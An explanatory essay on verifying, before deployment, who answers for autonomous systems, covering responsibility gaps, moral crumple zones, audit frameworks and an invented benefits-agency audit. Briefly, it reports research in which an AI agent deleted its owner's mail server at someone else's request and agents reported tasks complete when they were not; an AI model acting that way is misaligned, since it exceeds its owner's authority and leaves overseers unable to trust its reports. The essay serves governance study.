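# Checking Who Is Responsible Before Autonomous Systems Are Deployed

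## The 2013 proposal and the problem it addresses

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Examples include self-driving cars, weapons that choose their own targets, and software that decides benefit claims. When such a system does harm, someone should explain what happened, and perhaps pay for it or face punishment, but it is often unclear who. One response is to have an authority check, before a system goes into use, that there are people who will answer for it.

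Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University, proposed such a check on 20 May 2013 at the Center for Law, Science & Innovation's *First Annual Conference on Governance of Emerging Technologies* in Chandler, Arizona. *Engineering for Responsibility* (Wallach, 2013) starts from a principle he considered foundational, that a human agent, whether a person or a corporation, is responsible for the harms that follow from deploying any technology, and potentially accountable and liable for them. He thought that increasingly autonomous robots and the enthusiasm around them both threatened this principle. People were already calling for lower liability to help the robotics industry, and for no-fault insurance to ease robots into transport and service work. Others wanted to develop drones for armies and then bring them into domestic use with little or no public debate.

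Wallach's proposal to reinforce the principle had four elements. First, under the name "engineering for responsibility", he asked designers to work out who will answer for a robot's actions as part of the design, and to reject designs where nobody could answer for them. Second, machines must not make decisions that harm humans, above all decisions that kill them. Third, any dilution of human responsibility must be short-term and leave the core principle intact. Fourth, a governance mechanism would monitor whether developers and deployers (the organisations that build a system, and those that put it to use) have established lines of responsibility for each new system, meaning traceable links from what the system may do to whoever must answer for it. It would also watch for technologies about to cross a threshold that poses serious dangers.

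These tasks call for different skills. Checking lines of responsibility requires examining people, contracts and organisations, while warning of a threshold requires measuring what machines can do and how close they are to doing more. Either task alone would miss some problems, because a company might name a responsible officer for a system far too dangerous to release, and a harmless-looking system might have nobody in charge of it.

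Wallach left most of the mechanism's design open. He did not say whether a government agency, a professional body or a private group would run it, or whether it could block a deployment, fine a company or only publish its findings. He also offered no test for when a line of responsibility counts as established. He noted the need for a neutral party to monitor the likely capabilities of robot soldiers, and the next day *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Marchant and Wallach, 2013) outlined a coordinating committee to flag gaps in governance. Neither idea included a procedure for checking who is responsible for what.

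### Unpredictable machines and many hands

According to Wallach, the old principle is harder to uphold because designers cannot always predict what complex systems will do in new situations, and because many people help build them.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, had used the operating manual to explain the loss of prediction. A manual passes control of a device from manufacturer to operator by specifying what the device will do in normal use. The operator is then responsible for the results if the device behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement because no manual can list behaviour that a machine has yet to acquire.

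One of Matthias's cases was the lifts in a high-rise office building. Their software adapts to the building's traffic through reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error. During a week-long conference on floor 34, it may learn to leave idle lifts waiting there. But learning this way involves mistakes, and one day the software strands an executive for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the program will eventually settle on the shortest overall waiting times, but it could not have predicted that particular wait.

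Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, distinguishes between systems that finish learning before deployment and those that continue afterwards. Engineers can analyse and test a function that a machine has finished learning, much as they test other products. If the system keeps learning after deployment, its behaviour comes to depend on data that neither designers nor users can predict or control, so it may later behave differently from when it was checked at release.

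The "problem of many hands" is the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people contributed to an outcome. Wallach credited the phrase to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, last revised 2023) gives the Therac-25 as a classic example. This computer-controlled radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s, which contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Any one of these failings alone might have killed nobody, and Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame a single person.

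Wallach's own example was a $5.3 million accident on 6 December 1999 involving a Global Hawk, an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft. He listed it under coordination in "joint cognitive systems", in which people and machines share the work.

Nissenbaum attributed only part of the problem to complexity. Besides many hands, she named other barriers to accountability that are closer to bad habits: people accept bugs as a fact of life, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming responsibility for how well it works. A monitor could address these habits even if it could not make machines more predictable.

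### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm from an autonomous system for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible, however complete the investigation. The Therac-25 case was different because there were responsible people, probably several, and the difficulty was working out who had done what.

Matthias's argument for such gaps starts from a premise about control, that it is just to hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable actions based on them. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar thought to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked who should face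 it when the machine does it. The programmers may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and in any case they could neither control nor predict what it would choose. The commanding officer ordered it into action but did not pick the target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it in a way that would satisfy a grieving relative.

Sparrow concluded that it would be unethical to deploy such a weapon, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered stipulating that the officer is responsible, which would formally fill the gap but would punish officers for things they could not control. Criminal law has a similar problem. Human Rights Watch (2015) pointed out that a programmer or manufacturer might neither intend nor foresee a robot's wrongful acts, and that commanders are responsible for a subordinate's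 crime only if they knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it.

Other philosophers doubt that the gap exists. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook on AI, disputes the premise about control. In its example, a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She has no control of the car at that moment, but on the chapter's account she is responsible because she knew of the risk and decided to drive. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is in much the same position, because he cannot say when or where it will kill civilians but knows that it may. In Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), Johnson and Noorman argue that if a gap does open, it will be because people chose to deploy technologies without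 knowing how they would behave, and that the complexity of the technology will be no excuse.

This reply seems right for foreseeable kinds of harm, but the 2025 chapter concedes that a gap may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable. It is hard to say how much harm falls into that gap. Sparrow's bomber, which acts on reasons of its own, was far more advanced than the weapons of 2007, and he granted that existing ones were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. Whichever side is right, the decision to deploy is central, because the critics think it is the act people must answer for, and Matthias and Sparrow think it is close to the last point at which anyone was in control.

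Wallach disagrees with Matthias about how to respond to the gap. Matthias thought that society must either stop using learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap. Wallach's proposal in effect applies the first option to individual designs. He proposes that engineers abandon a system if nobody could be held responsible for it, and keep the rest.

### Kinds of responsibility, before and after

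A monitor would need a definition of the kind of responsibility it was checking for. Someone is morally responsible for an act if it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm or accept punishment for it.

These often go together, but not always. Under strict liability, the keeper of a tiger that escapes must pay for any harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. Asaro discusses proposals to extend this rule to robots. It would compensate victims even where nobody was to blame, though he worries that the large and uncertain risk would deter makers of useful machines. Nissenbaum had a different objection to relying on liability. Once the injured party has found someone to pay, nobody else has to answer for the harm, whereas accountability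 extends to everyone connected with the outcome. An insurance policy might therefore settle who pays for a robot's accidents without showing a monitor who is looking after the robot.

After an accident, people ask who was at fault, but before one they can ask what each person has a duty to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn that illustrates the difference. A programmer who was asked to write software to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole solved that problem but did not consider that a patient might be in the way. A technician later set the device to tabletop height without realising that a patient was still underneath, and it crushed the patient. Investigators could argue at length about how to divide the blame between the programmer and the technician. Someone checking the system before installation could have asked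 the simpler question of whether it was anybody's job to think about patients under the device.

A check before deployment has to concern forward-looking duties, because no harm has happened yet for which anyone could be blamed. It can identify who must test the system, who must monitor it in use and who must explain what happened if it goes wrong. Whether those people are able to do so is a separate question. The check cannot settle blame in advance, since harm may occur even if everyone does their duty, but it does make blame easier to assign later. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a person who takes on a role with duties becomes a candidate for blame if she neglects them.

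Deployment may even be rather late to check who is responsible. Johnson and Noorman observe that Google's road tests of autonomous cars set off a debate about liability law in California and Nevada only after engineers had made decisions about how the cars should behave. Such decisions can rule out some ways of assigning responsibility later. After a crash, for example, investigators can reconstruct the chain of events from the vehicle's own records, but only if someone decided to build in a recorder. This is a good reason to pair oversight with engineering for responsibility, as Wallach did.

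### The five Rules

For a statement of what individuals owe, Wallach turned to a document that its signatories call "The Rules". According to Miller (2011), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, a group of philosophers, computer scientists, practitioners and lawyers began it at a workshop in March 2010. By the end of 2012, as Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, report, more than 50 people from nine countries had signed. The Rules concern "computing artefacts", which take in software as well as machines that run it, and the "sociotechnical systems" around them, meaning the artefact together with the people, laws, customs and infrastructure that make its use possible. In summary:

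1. Those who design, develop or deploy an artefact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with one another and with people who knowingly use it.
2. Shared responsibility is not a zero-sum game. One person's responsibility does not shrink because more people join in, and each must answer for the artefact's behaviour and effects after deployment, so far as he or she could reasonably foresee them.
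3. Knowing users are morally responsible for the use they make of it.
4. Designing, developing, deploying or using an artefact responsibly takes a reasonable effort to consider the sociotechnical system around it.
5. Nobody who designs, develops, deploys, promotes or evaluates an artefact should deceive users about it, its foreseeable effects or its surrounding system.

Rule 2 addresses the problem of many hands by rejecting a common excuse in large projects, that one engineer among a hundred bears only one per cent of the responsibility. Under Rule 2, the people who tested the Therac-25 software badly are no less responsible because others ignored the accident reports. Likewise, adding names to the list of people responsible for a monitor does not reduce the responsibility of anyone already on it. The rule does not divide up the work, however, so a hundred people may each be answerable and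 still all assume that somebody else is checking the alarms.

The Rules also have little force. Unlike a professional code of ethics, they belong to no organisation, and Grodzinsky and colleagues describe them as an attempt to change people's minds and leave open whether the Rules have any discernible effect on society. They also note the irony that most software developers disclaim all warranties, even when customers use a program exactly as intended. A developer could sign the Rules, accept moral responsibility for a product and still refuse by contract to pay for the damage it does.

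Foreseeability is the weaker point for autonomous systems. Rules 1 and 2 cover only effects that a person could foresee, and Matthias's argument begins at that limit. If a learning machine does something that nobody could reasonably have expected, all hundred of its engineers can follow the Rules and none of them will be answerable for it. Rule 4 reduces this problem somewhat, since a developer who made no reasonable effort to study where and how people would use the system can hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

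## What counts as an established line of responsibility

Wallach wanted a monitor to check that lines of responsibility exist, but he gave no test for them. The easiest evidence to ask for, a name on a form, proves little because the person named may have no power over the system, may not understand it, or may not know they have the role. No single author has set out a full test, but philosophers and people who study accidents have together described enough failures to suggest six conditions. A line of responsibility should lead to a named person or body who has the authority to stop the system, can understand it, knows and accepts the role, and must answer to someone. The sixth condition is that every stage between developer and deployer has such a person or body.

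### The six conditions

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which it was unclear who was responsible. For two weeks, twenty researchers tested and tried to break a set of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can send email, run commands and edit files by themselves. One agent deleted its owner's mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. The paper lists five candidates for blame without choosing between them: the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had not set up access controls, the developers of the software that gave the agent unrestricted access to the command line, and the company that trained the model. A monitor would have wanted to know in advance who decides whose orders the agent may follow. If the answer is a company or a department, the monitor should also ask who acts for it, because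 large organisations can cause harm with nobody to blame even without AI, as *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out.

The named person needs authority. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines authority as the formal right to trigger a decision that is irreversible or binds others, where the organisation recognises the holder as the one who decides. This definition covers approval, but many harms appear only afterwards, so a monitor should also require the right to stop what was approved. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, on 28 March 1979. The accident began with a clogged filter that had caused problems for weeks. Managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor, and Elish judges that the operators on duty had too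 little information or authority to put things right.

Romanchuk and Bondar define capacity as the ability to work out, in the time available, what went into a decision, what happened to it and how it could go wrong, well enough to take responsibility for it. Even an expert lacks capacity if she is short of time or cannot see the underlying material. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, had control of the aircraft but could not make sense of what it was doing. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The angle then became so steep that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. The warning sounded again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, even though lowering it was the correct response. The aircraft hit the water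 four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

People must also know that the job is theirs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their effects on privacy or political freedom is not her responsibility. Others know their duty but cannot carry it out, such as soldiers who understand the law of war but have too little training on a new AI weapon, or cannot resist pressure from superiors to misuse it. Accepting responsibility adds something to knowing about it, because someone who has agreed to answer for a system cannot later claim that nobody asked her. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, thinks that companies will put safety first only if they publicly accept real consequences for whatever goes wrong. He and a co-author had earlier applied this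 idea to automated warfare.

Accountability requires a second party to hear and judge the explanation. The political scientist Mark Bovens, whose definition Santoni de Sio and Mecacci adopt, calls this party a "forum". Several American states did not meet this condition when they automated decisions about welfare benefits. Virginia Eubanks, who studied these systems, describes private contractors that could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes. The contractors had taken over part of the state's work but not its duty to explain itself to citizens.

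The chain between developer and deployer can be long. For an automated car, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list the driver, the car maker, a supplier of digital systems, a machine-learning company, other drivers whose data feed the system, and separate agencies for standards, traffic and licences. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that matches each party to the components it developed, deployed or maintains. But such a register can leave out responsibility for how the components work together. The paper describes an agent assembled from add-on "skills", each of which had an owner and had passed a safety review. No one owned the combination, which broke regulations in a way that no review of a single skill could have detected.

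### Approval without understanding

Capacity is the condition most likely to fail unnoticed as systems grow faster. Romanchuk and Bondar examine a common arrangement in which AI agents write changes to software, automated tests check them and a human reviewer approves them. They use the term "responsibility vacuum" for a decision that has taken effect although nobody had both authority over it and capacity for it. For a decision D and any person or body E:

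Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) and, for every E, not [Authority(E, D) and Capacity(E, D)]

The definition requires the same person to have both the authority to decide on a change and the time and knowledge to understand it. There is still a responsibility vacuum if a reviewer has the authority but the engineer who understands the change has no say in the decision.

The argument compares two rates. G is the number of decisions per day that need approval, and H is the number that a reviewer can meaningfully check. While G is no greater than H, the reviewer can check every decision. Once G exceeds some multiple of H, she doesn't have enough time to understand each one, so she relies on substitutes such as passing automated tests. G has no fixed ceiling because agents can work in parallel, whereas H grows at best in proportion to the number of staff. Some volume of work will therefore be too much for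 any given team. The argument assumes that a person must sign off each decision, that nobody takes responsibility for decisions in bulk, and that the organisation prefers speed to thoroughness. It covers only decisions that are irreversible or costly to get wrong.

Suppose that agents produce 200 changes a day, each needs 15 minutes of review, and the reviewer has six hours a day. She has time to understand 24 changes, and she signs off on the other 176 without understanding them. Reviewing all 200 would take 50 hours, so the company would need nine such reviewers. If she instead divides her time equally, each change gets one minute and 48 seconds, and she may well understand none of them.

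Romanchuk and Bondar believe that real checking cannot partly survive beyond the breaking point. The example suggests otherwise, since a reviewer who picks 24 changes and reads them properly is still fully responsible for those 24. How much checking survives depends on how she spends her time. Their model also has not been calibrated against data, and its software examples are schematic. They say they need to show only that a breaking point exists, not measure where it lies. That is enough to show that any team can be overloaded, but not that a particular team has been. To find out, a monitor would have to time the reviews and test what the reviewers had understood. The approval records would not help much, because all 200 approvals look the same.

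More automated testing does not solve this, in their view. It can show that a program builds and passes the existing tests, but not that those tests are sufficient or that the change does what anyone intended. A reviewer who sees more passing tests but has no more time will read less of the code, and after a failure she can cite the tests. The tests may rest on the agent's own report that it had finished, and the software coordinating the agents may have checked only that the agent made such a report. Shapira and colleagues provide some evidence that these reports are unreliable. In several of their cases, agents reported a task complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

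Romanchuk and Bondar offer organisations three choices: slow the agents to a pace people can match, make someone responsible for whole batches or systems, or let the system deploy changes by itself and treat the results as the organisation's liability. Slowing the agents gives up much of the benefit of automation, and they concede that the third choice formally acknowledges the responsibility vacuum without filling it.

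Assigning an owner to each batch looks like the most practical remedy, but the owner will understand the individual changes no better than the reviewer did. She can understand the process, including which kinds of change the agents may make, how often they go wrong and how quickly the team can reverse them. Reading a sample of the changes would help her find common faults, but she would probably miss rare ones. Suppose she spends her six hours reading a random 24 of the day's 200 changes and never misses a fault in one she reads. She has a 73 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty change if ten of the 200 are faulty, but only a 12 per cent chance if just one is.

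The remedy is therefore reasonable for mistakes that are frequent or easy to undo. For rare and irreversible ones, it would be better to separate the dangerous decisions from the rest. If only 20 of the 200 changes were irreversible, one person could review those 20 in five hours. The batch owner would also need the power to halt everything at once. Romanchuk and Bondar mention a precedent in high-frequency trading, where regulators introduced circuit breakers after automated trading had become too fast for humans to oversee.

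### The moral crumple zone

A batch owner without these powers would mainly be someone to blame. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology instead.

At Three Mile Island, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator. The operators had to infer the amount from another tank, which stayed full, so they wrongly thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. The presidential commission that investigated found systemic problems, including the design of the control room, but it too stated that the accident would have been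 minor except for human failures.

Aviation rules can have a similar effect. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and this has not changed as computers have taken over more of the flying. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, as on Flight 447, the certified software still counts as having worked correctly, so only the pilot counts as having failed.

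Elish drew on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, mostly American, so her work cannot show how common crumple zones are. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation accidents, where the manufacturer took the blame, partly because the public heard of them only after months of inquiry. She expected crumple zones to recur with self-driving cars, and cited the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

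A monitor can mistake a crumple zone for a good line of responsibility, because it has a named person and often a formal grant of authority. If an examiner asks for nothing more, companies may create new crumple zones by appointing someone just to satisfy the form. A monitor can tell the difference by asking what that person could have seen and done in a particular emergency, and how quickly.

### What a check beforehand can close

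Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people use "responsibility gap" for four different problems. The distinction matters to a monitor because a check before deployment can help much more with some of these problems than with others. The table's last column is a judgement based on the six conditions.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example | Can a check beforehand close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | People have a legitimate excuse for a harm | An avoidable car crash that no individual could predict or prevent | No, though it can remove some excuses |
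| Moral accountability | People cannot explain their actions to one another | A doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | In part |
| Public accountability | Citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body | A government that relies on a private company's system | In large part |
| Active responsibility | People do not know their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it | Engineers who consider only the technical benefits | Yes for knowledge and training, less so for motivation |

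The gap in active responsibility is the most suitable target because it exists before anything has gone wrong. An examiner can ask the engineers what they think their duties are and have them rehearse an emergency, but will find it harder to establish whether they would stand up to a manager who is pressing to meet a deadline.

Public accountability depends on contracts and institutions, which a government can arrange in advance. It can refuse to buy a system unless the supplier agrees to explain its decisions, and it can name the office that will hear complaints. Moral accountability is more difficult, because how the software works is part of the reason the doctor cannot explain a diagnosis. If the examiner finds this problem, the examiner can only recommend a more transparent system or restrict the use of this one.

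Matthias's argument applies to culpability. A check can put known risks on record, so that fewer people can later say they did not know about them, but it cannot make an unforeseeable event foreseeable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the four gaps are connected and warn against "solutionism", the belief that a new technical or legal tool will close them by itself. Relying on a responsibility register would be solutionism if nobody asked the people listed in it what they could do.

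### The deployment readiness condition

Hu and colleagues have written something close to a formal version of the test. "Provenance" in their paper means a record of how each component and party contributed to an outcome. A system of AI agents meets their "deployment readiness condition" if, in summary:

1. Documents show how its components depend on one another, at every level.
2. Tests cover every combination of components that has any chance of operating together.
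3. Every party has a "responsibility envelope", a statement to those further down the chain of what it must do and where the limits of its intervention lie.
4. People have rehearsed the plans for responding to incidents.
5. The developers have confirmed with users that the procedures for informed consent work.

An examiner could verify the rehearsal by attending it, and could check informed consent by asking a sample of users what they thought they had agreed to. An examiner could also check the envelopes to some extent, by reading them and asking each party whether it recognises its own duties. The envelopes must include weights for different kinds of responsibility, such as legal and ethical. An examiner could confirm that the weights exist but could hardly confirm that they are right. Hu and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the weights and want them to do so openly.

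Dependencies are harder to check. The examiner can test the documents by tracing a few possible harms through them, but cannot prove that nothing is missing. The demand to test every combination of skills is unworkable. An agent with 20 add-on skills has 190 possible pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more, and users may add skills after release. In practice, an examiner would have to accept tests of only the most dangerous combinations, and someone would have to decide which combinations are the most dangerous.

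The same paper also proposes to calculate responsibility after a harm. A party's causal contribution is a difference between two probabilities:

contribution = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, had the party's relevant decisions been removed)

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to this contribution, provided that a reasonably informed actor in its role could have foreseen the harm. This condition stops a company from escaping responsibility by choosing not to find out about the risks. Nobody can observe the contribution directly, so investigators would have to estimate it, for example by replaying events with one element changed.

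Their preliminary experiments are narrower. Across four benchmarks of agent tasks, they trained monitors to predict from an agent's early activity whether the task would fail. The monitors did much better than chance, but predicting a failure does not identify who is responsible for it. In one example, the monitor flagged a misdirected search query, and the researchers attributed this to the skill's developer for not specifying the limits of the search. That attribution was a human judgement that a developer could dispute.

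In this scheme, all parties' shares of responsibility add up to one. Institutions such as standards bodies and certifiers take whatever is left over, but only if they had the authority and capacity to close the gap and failed to do so. The scheme therefore still leaves some responsibility unassigned when nobody could have foreseen a harm and no institution could have dealt with it.

### Whether a remaining gap matters

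The philosopher Peter Königs argued in 2022 that such gaps in responsibility need not worry us much. As Champagne quotes him, he grants that they may arise, but only where the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. A negligent manufacturer, programmer or operator is still to blame, however autonomous the machine is. People therefore still have a reason to take care, which answers what Königs considers the most compelling worry, that they will stop trying to prevent harm if nobody is responsible for it.

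Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, also compare AI with ordinary engineering. They point out that bridges sometimes collapse with nobody to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept the same of AI if designers keep the risk as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable but think the comparison assumes too much. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but it is disputed whether anyone can set such a standard for AI.

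One of Champagne's two main replies to Königs is about meaning. Champagne argues that responsibility is good and a gap is its absence, so admitting a gap means admitting a problem, just as calling an event a calamity means admitting that it is bad. Königs anticipated this reply and would say that there are no gaps if the word "gap" implies a problem. The disagreement then seems to be largely about words. It also depends on how a gap is defined. *Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that strong intuitions demand. On that definition, one could respond to a gap by giving up the intuition.

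The other, more substantial reply is Champagne's. He holds that nobody can foresee or limit what a truly autonomous machine does, because its actions have no causal link to its makers' decisions. Nobody would then have grounds to call the makers negligent after a harm, so any pressure on them has to come before release. But he means autonomy in a strict sense that resembles free will, and he says that nobody has yet built robots that can make their own decisions. The makers of today's systems can test them, restrict what they can do and withdraw them, so it still makes sense to ask whether the makers were careless.

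Königs has the stronger argument for these systems, but a monitor still has plenty to do under his position. It requires investigators to distinguish carelessness from bad luck, which they can do only if someone has established beforehand what care each party owed.

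## How an audit examines responsibility before deployment

In a responsibility audit, an examiner checks whether the people said to be responsible for a system exist, know they are responsible, and can act. Most published procedures for auditing AI have wider aims, such as finding bias or security faults, but several include instructions for checking who is responsible for what. Together they suggest eight steps: fix the scope, map the actors and stages, collect documents, interview the people named, test whether they can halt the system, rehearse an incident, report the gaps, and decide whether to release the system.

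### The published procedures

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, wrote a procedure for auditors who work inside the company that builds the system. It has five stages:

1. Scoping. The product team supplies its requirements and a statement of its principles. The auditors review the intended use and assess its likely effects on society.
2. Mapping. The auditors record who worked on the system and in what role, interview them, and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", which lists the ways the system could go wrong so that the auditors can decide what to test first.
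3. Artefact collection. The auditors use a checklist to see whether the team has produced the expected documents. These include a "model card", which describes how a model was built and how well it performs, and a "datasheet" on the data behind it.
4. Testing. The auditors try to make the system fail, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. Auditors and engineers agree on a plan to reduce the risks. The auditors gather all the documents in a "design history file", an idea from the medical device industry, and base their report on it.

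*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving this job to outside auditors. It calls for a risk assessment before a system goes into use, an audit trail from which investigators can reconstruct a failure, and adherence to the rules of each place and industry where the system operates. As in financial audits, auditors would apply rules with yes-or-no answers, which make results harder to fudge. Such rules work well for checking whether an agency has named an owner for a system, but to check whether the owner understands the system, someone would first have to devise a test and set a pass mark.

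*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of audit by what the auditor examines. In a governance audit, the auditor examines the company that develops a language model. Among other things, the auditor reviews its management, creates a dated record of the model's development and maps who is responsible for what. This requires access to premises, documents and staff. In a model audit, the auditor tests the model before anyone adapts it to a particular use, and needs the same access to it as the developer. An application audit examines a product built on the model, including its purpose and its effects on people, and continues after release. The auditor usually needs to see only the product's inputs and outputs. The results of each audit are used in the others. For example, application auditors check whether a product's designers accounted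 for the weaknesses that the model auditors found.

Under this division, only the model's developer undergoes a governance audit, because Mökander and colleagues thought there were too many application developers to audit them all this way. Yet the company that connects a model to a database and the organisation that deploys the model largely decide who can stop it and who hears complaints. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (2024) says in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* that developers and deployers should both be accountable, and that information should flow between them in both directions. A responsibility audit should therefore ask deployers the governance questions too, at least for systems that can do serious harm.

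The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, lists nine governance practices in its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* (2021). One is to define clear roles, responsibilities and delegated authority for an AI system. To check this, an auditor collects organisation charts, board charters and policies, assesses whether the organisation's structure allows timely corrections, and interviews staff to find out whether people at all levels understand their roles.

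The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar item, Govern 2.1, in its *AI Risk Management Framework*. It calls for organisations to document the roles and lines of communication for managing AI risks and make them clear to individuals and teams. In the accompanying Playbook, which is voluntary, NIST suggests asking who is ultimately responsible for the AI's decisions and whether that person knows its intended uses and limitations. NIST is currently revising the framework.

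There is little evidence of how well these procedures work. Raji and colleagues demonstrate their procedure on two fictional clients, and Falco and colleagues accept that their principles need testing on working systems. GAO based its practices mainly on a forum of experts, interviews and existing literature.

### An invented benefits agency

The rest of this section uses an invented example. A city agency buys an AI agent to sort claims for housing benefit. One company developed the language model, and another, the integrator, turned it into an agent that can read the agency's case files and send and receive its post. The agent works day and night and handles 240 claims a day. It passes about 200 to a team of caseworkers with a recommendation. The other 40 or so are missing documents, so the agent writes to the claimants and closes any claim that gets no reply within 14 days.

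The agency gives the auditor a chart with a real person's name in every row:

| Party | Person named | Responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Head of safety | How the model behaves |
| Integrator | Project manager | The agent, its tools and its link to the case files |
| Agency owner | Deputy director for benefits | The decision to use the agent, and its supervision |
| Caseworker | Senior caseworker, who leads the team | The final decision on every claim |

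### Scope, map and documents

The auditor must first establish which system and version are being audited, what the system will be used for and which laws apply. The best evidence of what an agent can do is the list of permissions in its software, because a description written for buyers or managers may leave things out. The easiest way to cheat at this step is to define the system too narrowly. For example, an agency might call its agent a sorting tool, which would hardly need a halt test if it only sorted. If the permissions show that the agent can also close claims and send letters, the auditor includes both in the scope.

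The auditor then makes a map that starts with each action the agent can take and shows who is responsible for it, whereas the agency's chart starts with people and lists their duties. For every action, the auditor needs to know who allowed it, who would notice a mistake, who can stop it and who would explain it to the claimant. The map should also include people who deal with the system only occasionally. Falco and colleagues give the example of a garage that repairs a flat tyre on a self-driving car and disturbs its sensors, causing a crash. They want a "chain of custody" in which everyone who works on the car has accreditation and insurance.

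An organisation can fake a responsibility map by copying its staff directory or putting one senior executive's name beside everything. To guard against this, the auditor picks a few claims from a trial run and follows each from arrival to outcome. At the benefits agency, this reveals the most serious error in the chart, which says the senior caseworker makes the final decision on every claim. The 40 or so claims with missing documents never reach a caseworker, and nobody decides them.

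The auditor then collects the documents that are supposed to give these people their powers: contracts, job descriptions, delegations of authority, rotas, test results and the incident plan. Raji and colleagues found that these documents may be scattered across teams or missing, and they allow auditors to write missing ones themselves or have the team do so. This is reasonable for a description of how a model works but riskier for a delegation of authority, because a letter written in the week of the audit does not show that anyone had the power before then or has ever used it. The auditor should accept dated originals with their revision history, and label anything written for the audit as such.

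Contracts need close review when a public body buys its system from a supplier. GAO advises that they give the buyer enough access to data, models and parameters for oversight and auditing. Without such a clause, the city's auditor might have to rely entirely on what the integrator says. The contracts here have two further problems. The model developer must tell the integrator about a new version, but the integrator need not tell the agency. The integrator also provides support only from nine to five on weekdays, although the agent runs around the clock.

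Documents about the model itself vary in form between companies. In July 2026 NIST published a first draft of guidance and templates for public documentation of AI, which may eventually make these documents easier to compare.

### Interviews, a halt test and a rehearsal

Documents set out what people are supposed to do, and the auditor interviews them to find out whether they know it. The auditor should see each person separately, without showing them the chart, and ask what they are responsible for, what would worry them and whom they would call. Mökander and colleagues advise keeping accountability separate from blame at this stage, presumably because people who fear punishment will say less. The auditor wants an account in the person's own words that agrees with what colleagues say. Managers can coach staff beforehand, but a coached answer tends to fail when the auditor asks about an unexpected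 case. NIST suggests that organisations have staff acknowledge and commit to their roles. A signature is useful evidence that someone accepted a role, though people often sign documents without reading them.

At the agency, the senior caseworker has never seen the chart. She believes the deputy director's office decides which claims to close, and the deputy director believes the caseworkers do. The auditor gives the senior caseworker 20 trial claims, having planted a wrong recommendation in five of them. She finds two of the five using the agent's summaries, and all five when the auditor lets her open the original documents. She is therefore competent to check the agent's work, but her screen does not show her enough information to do it.

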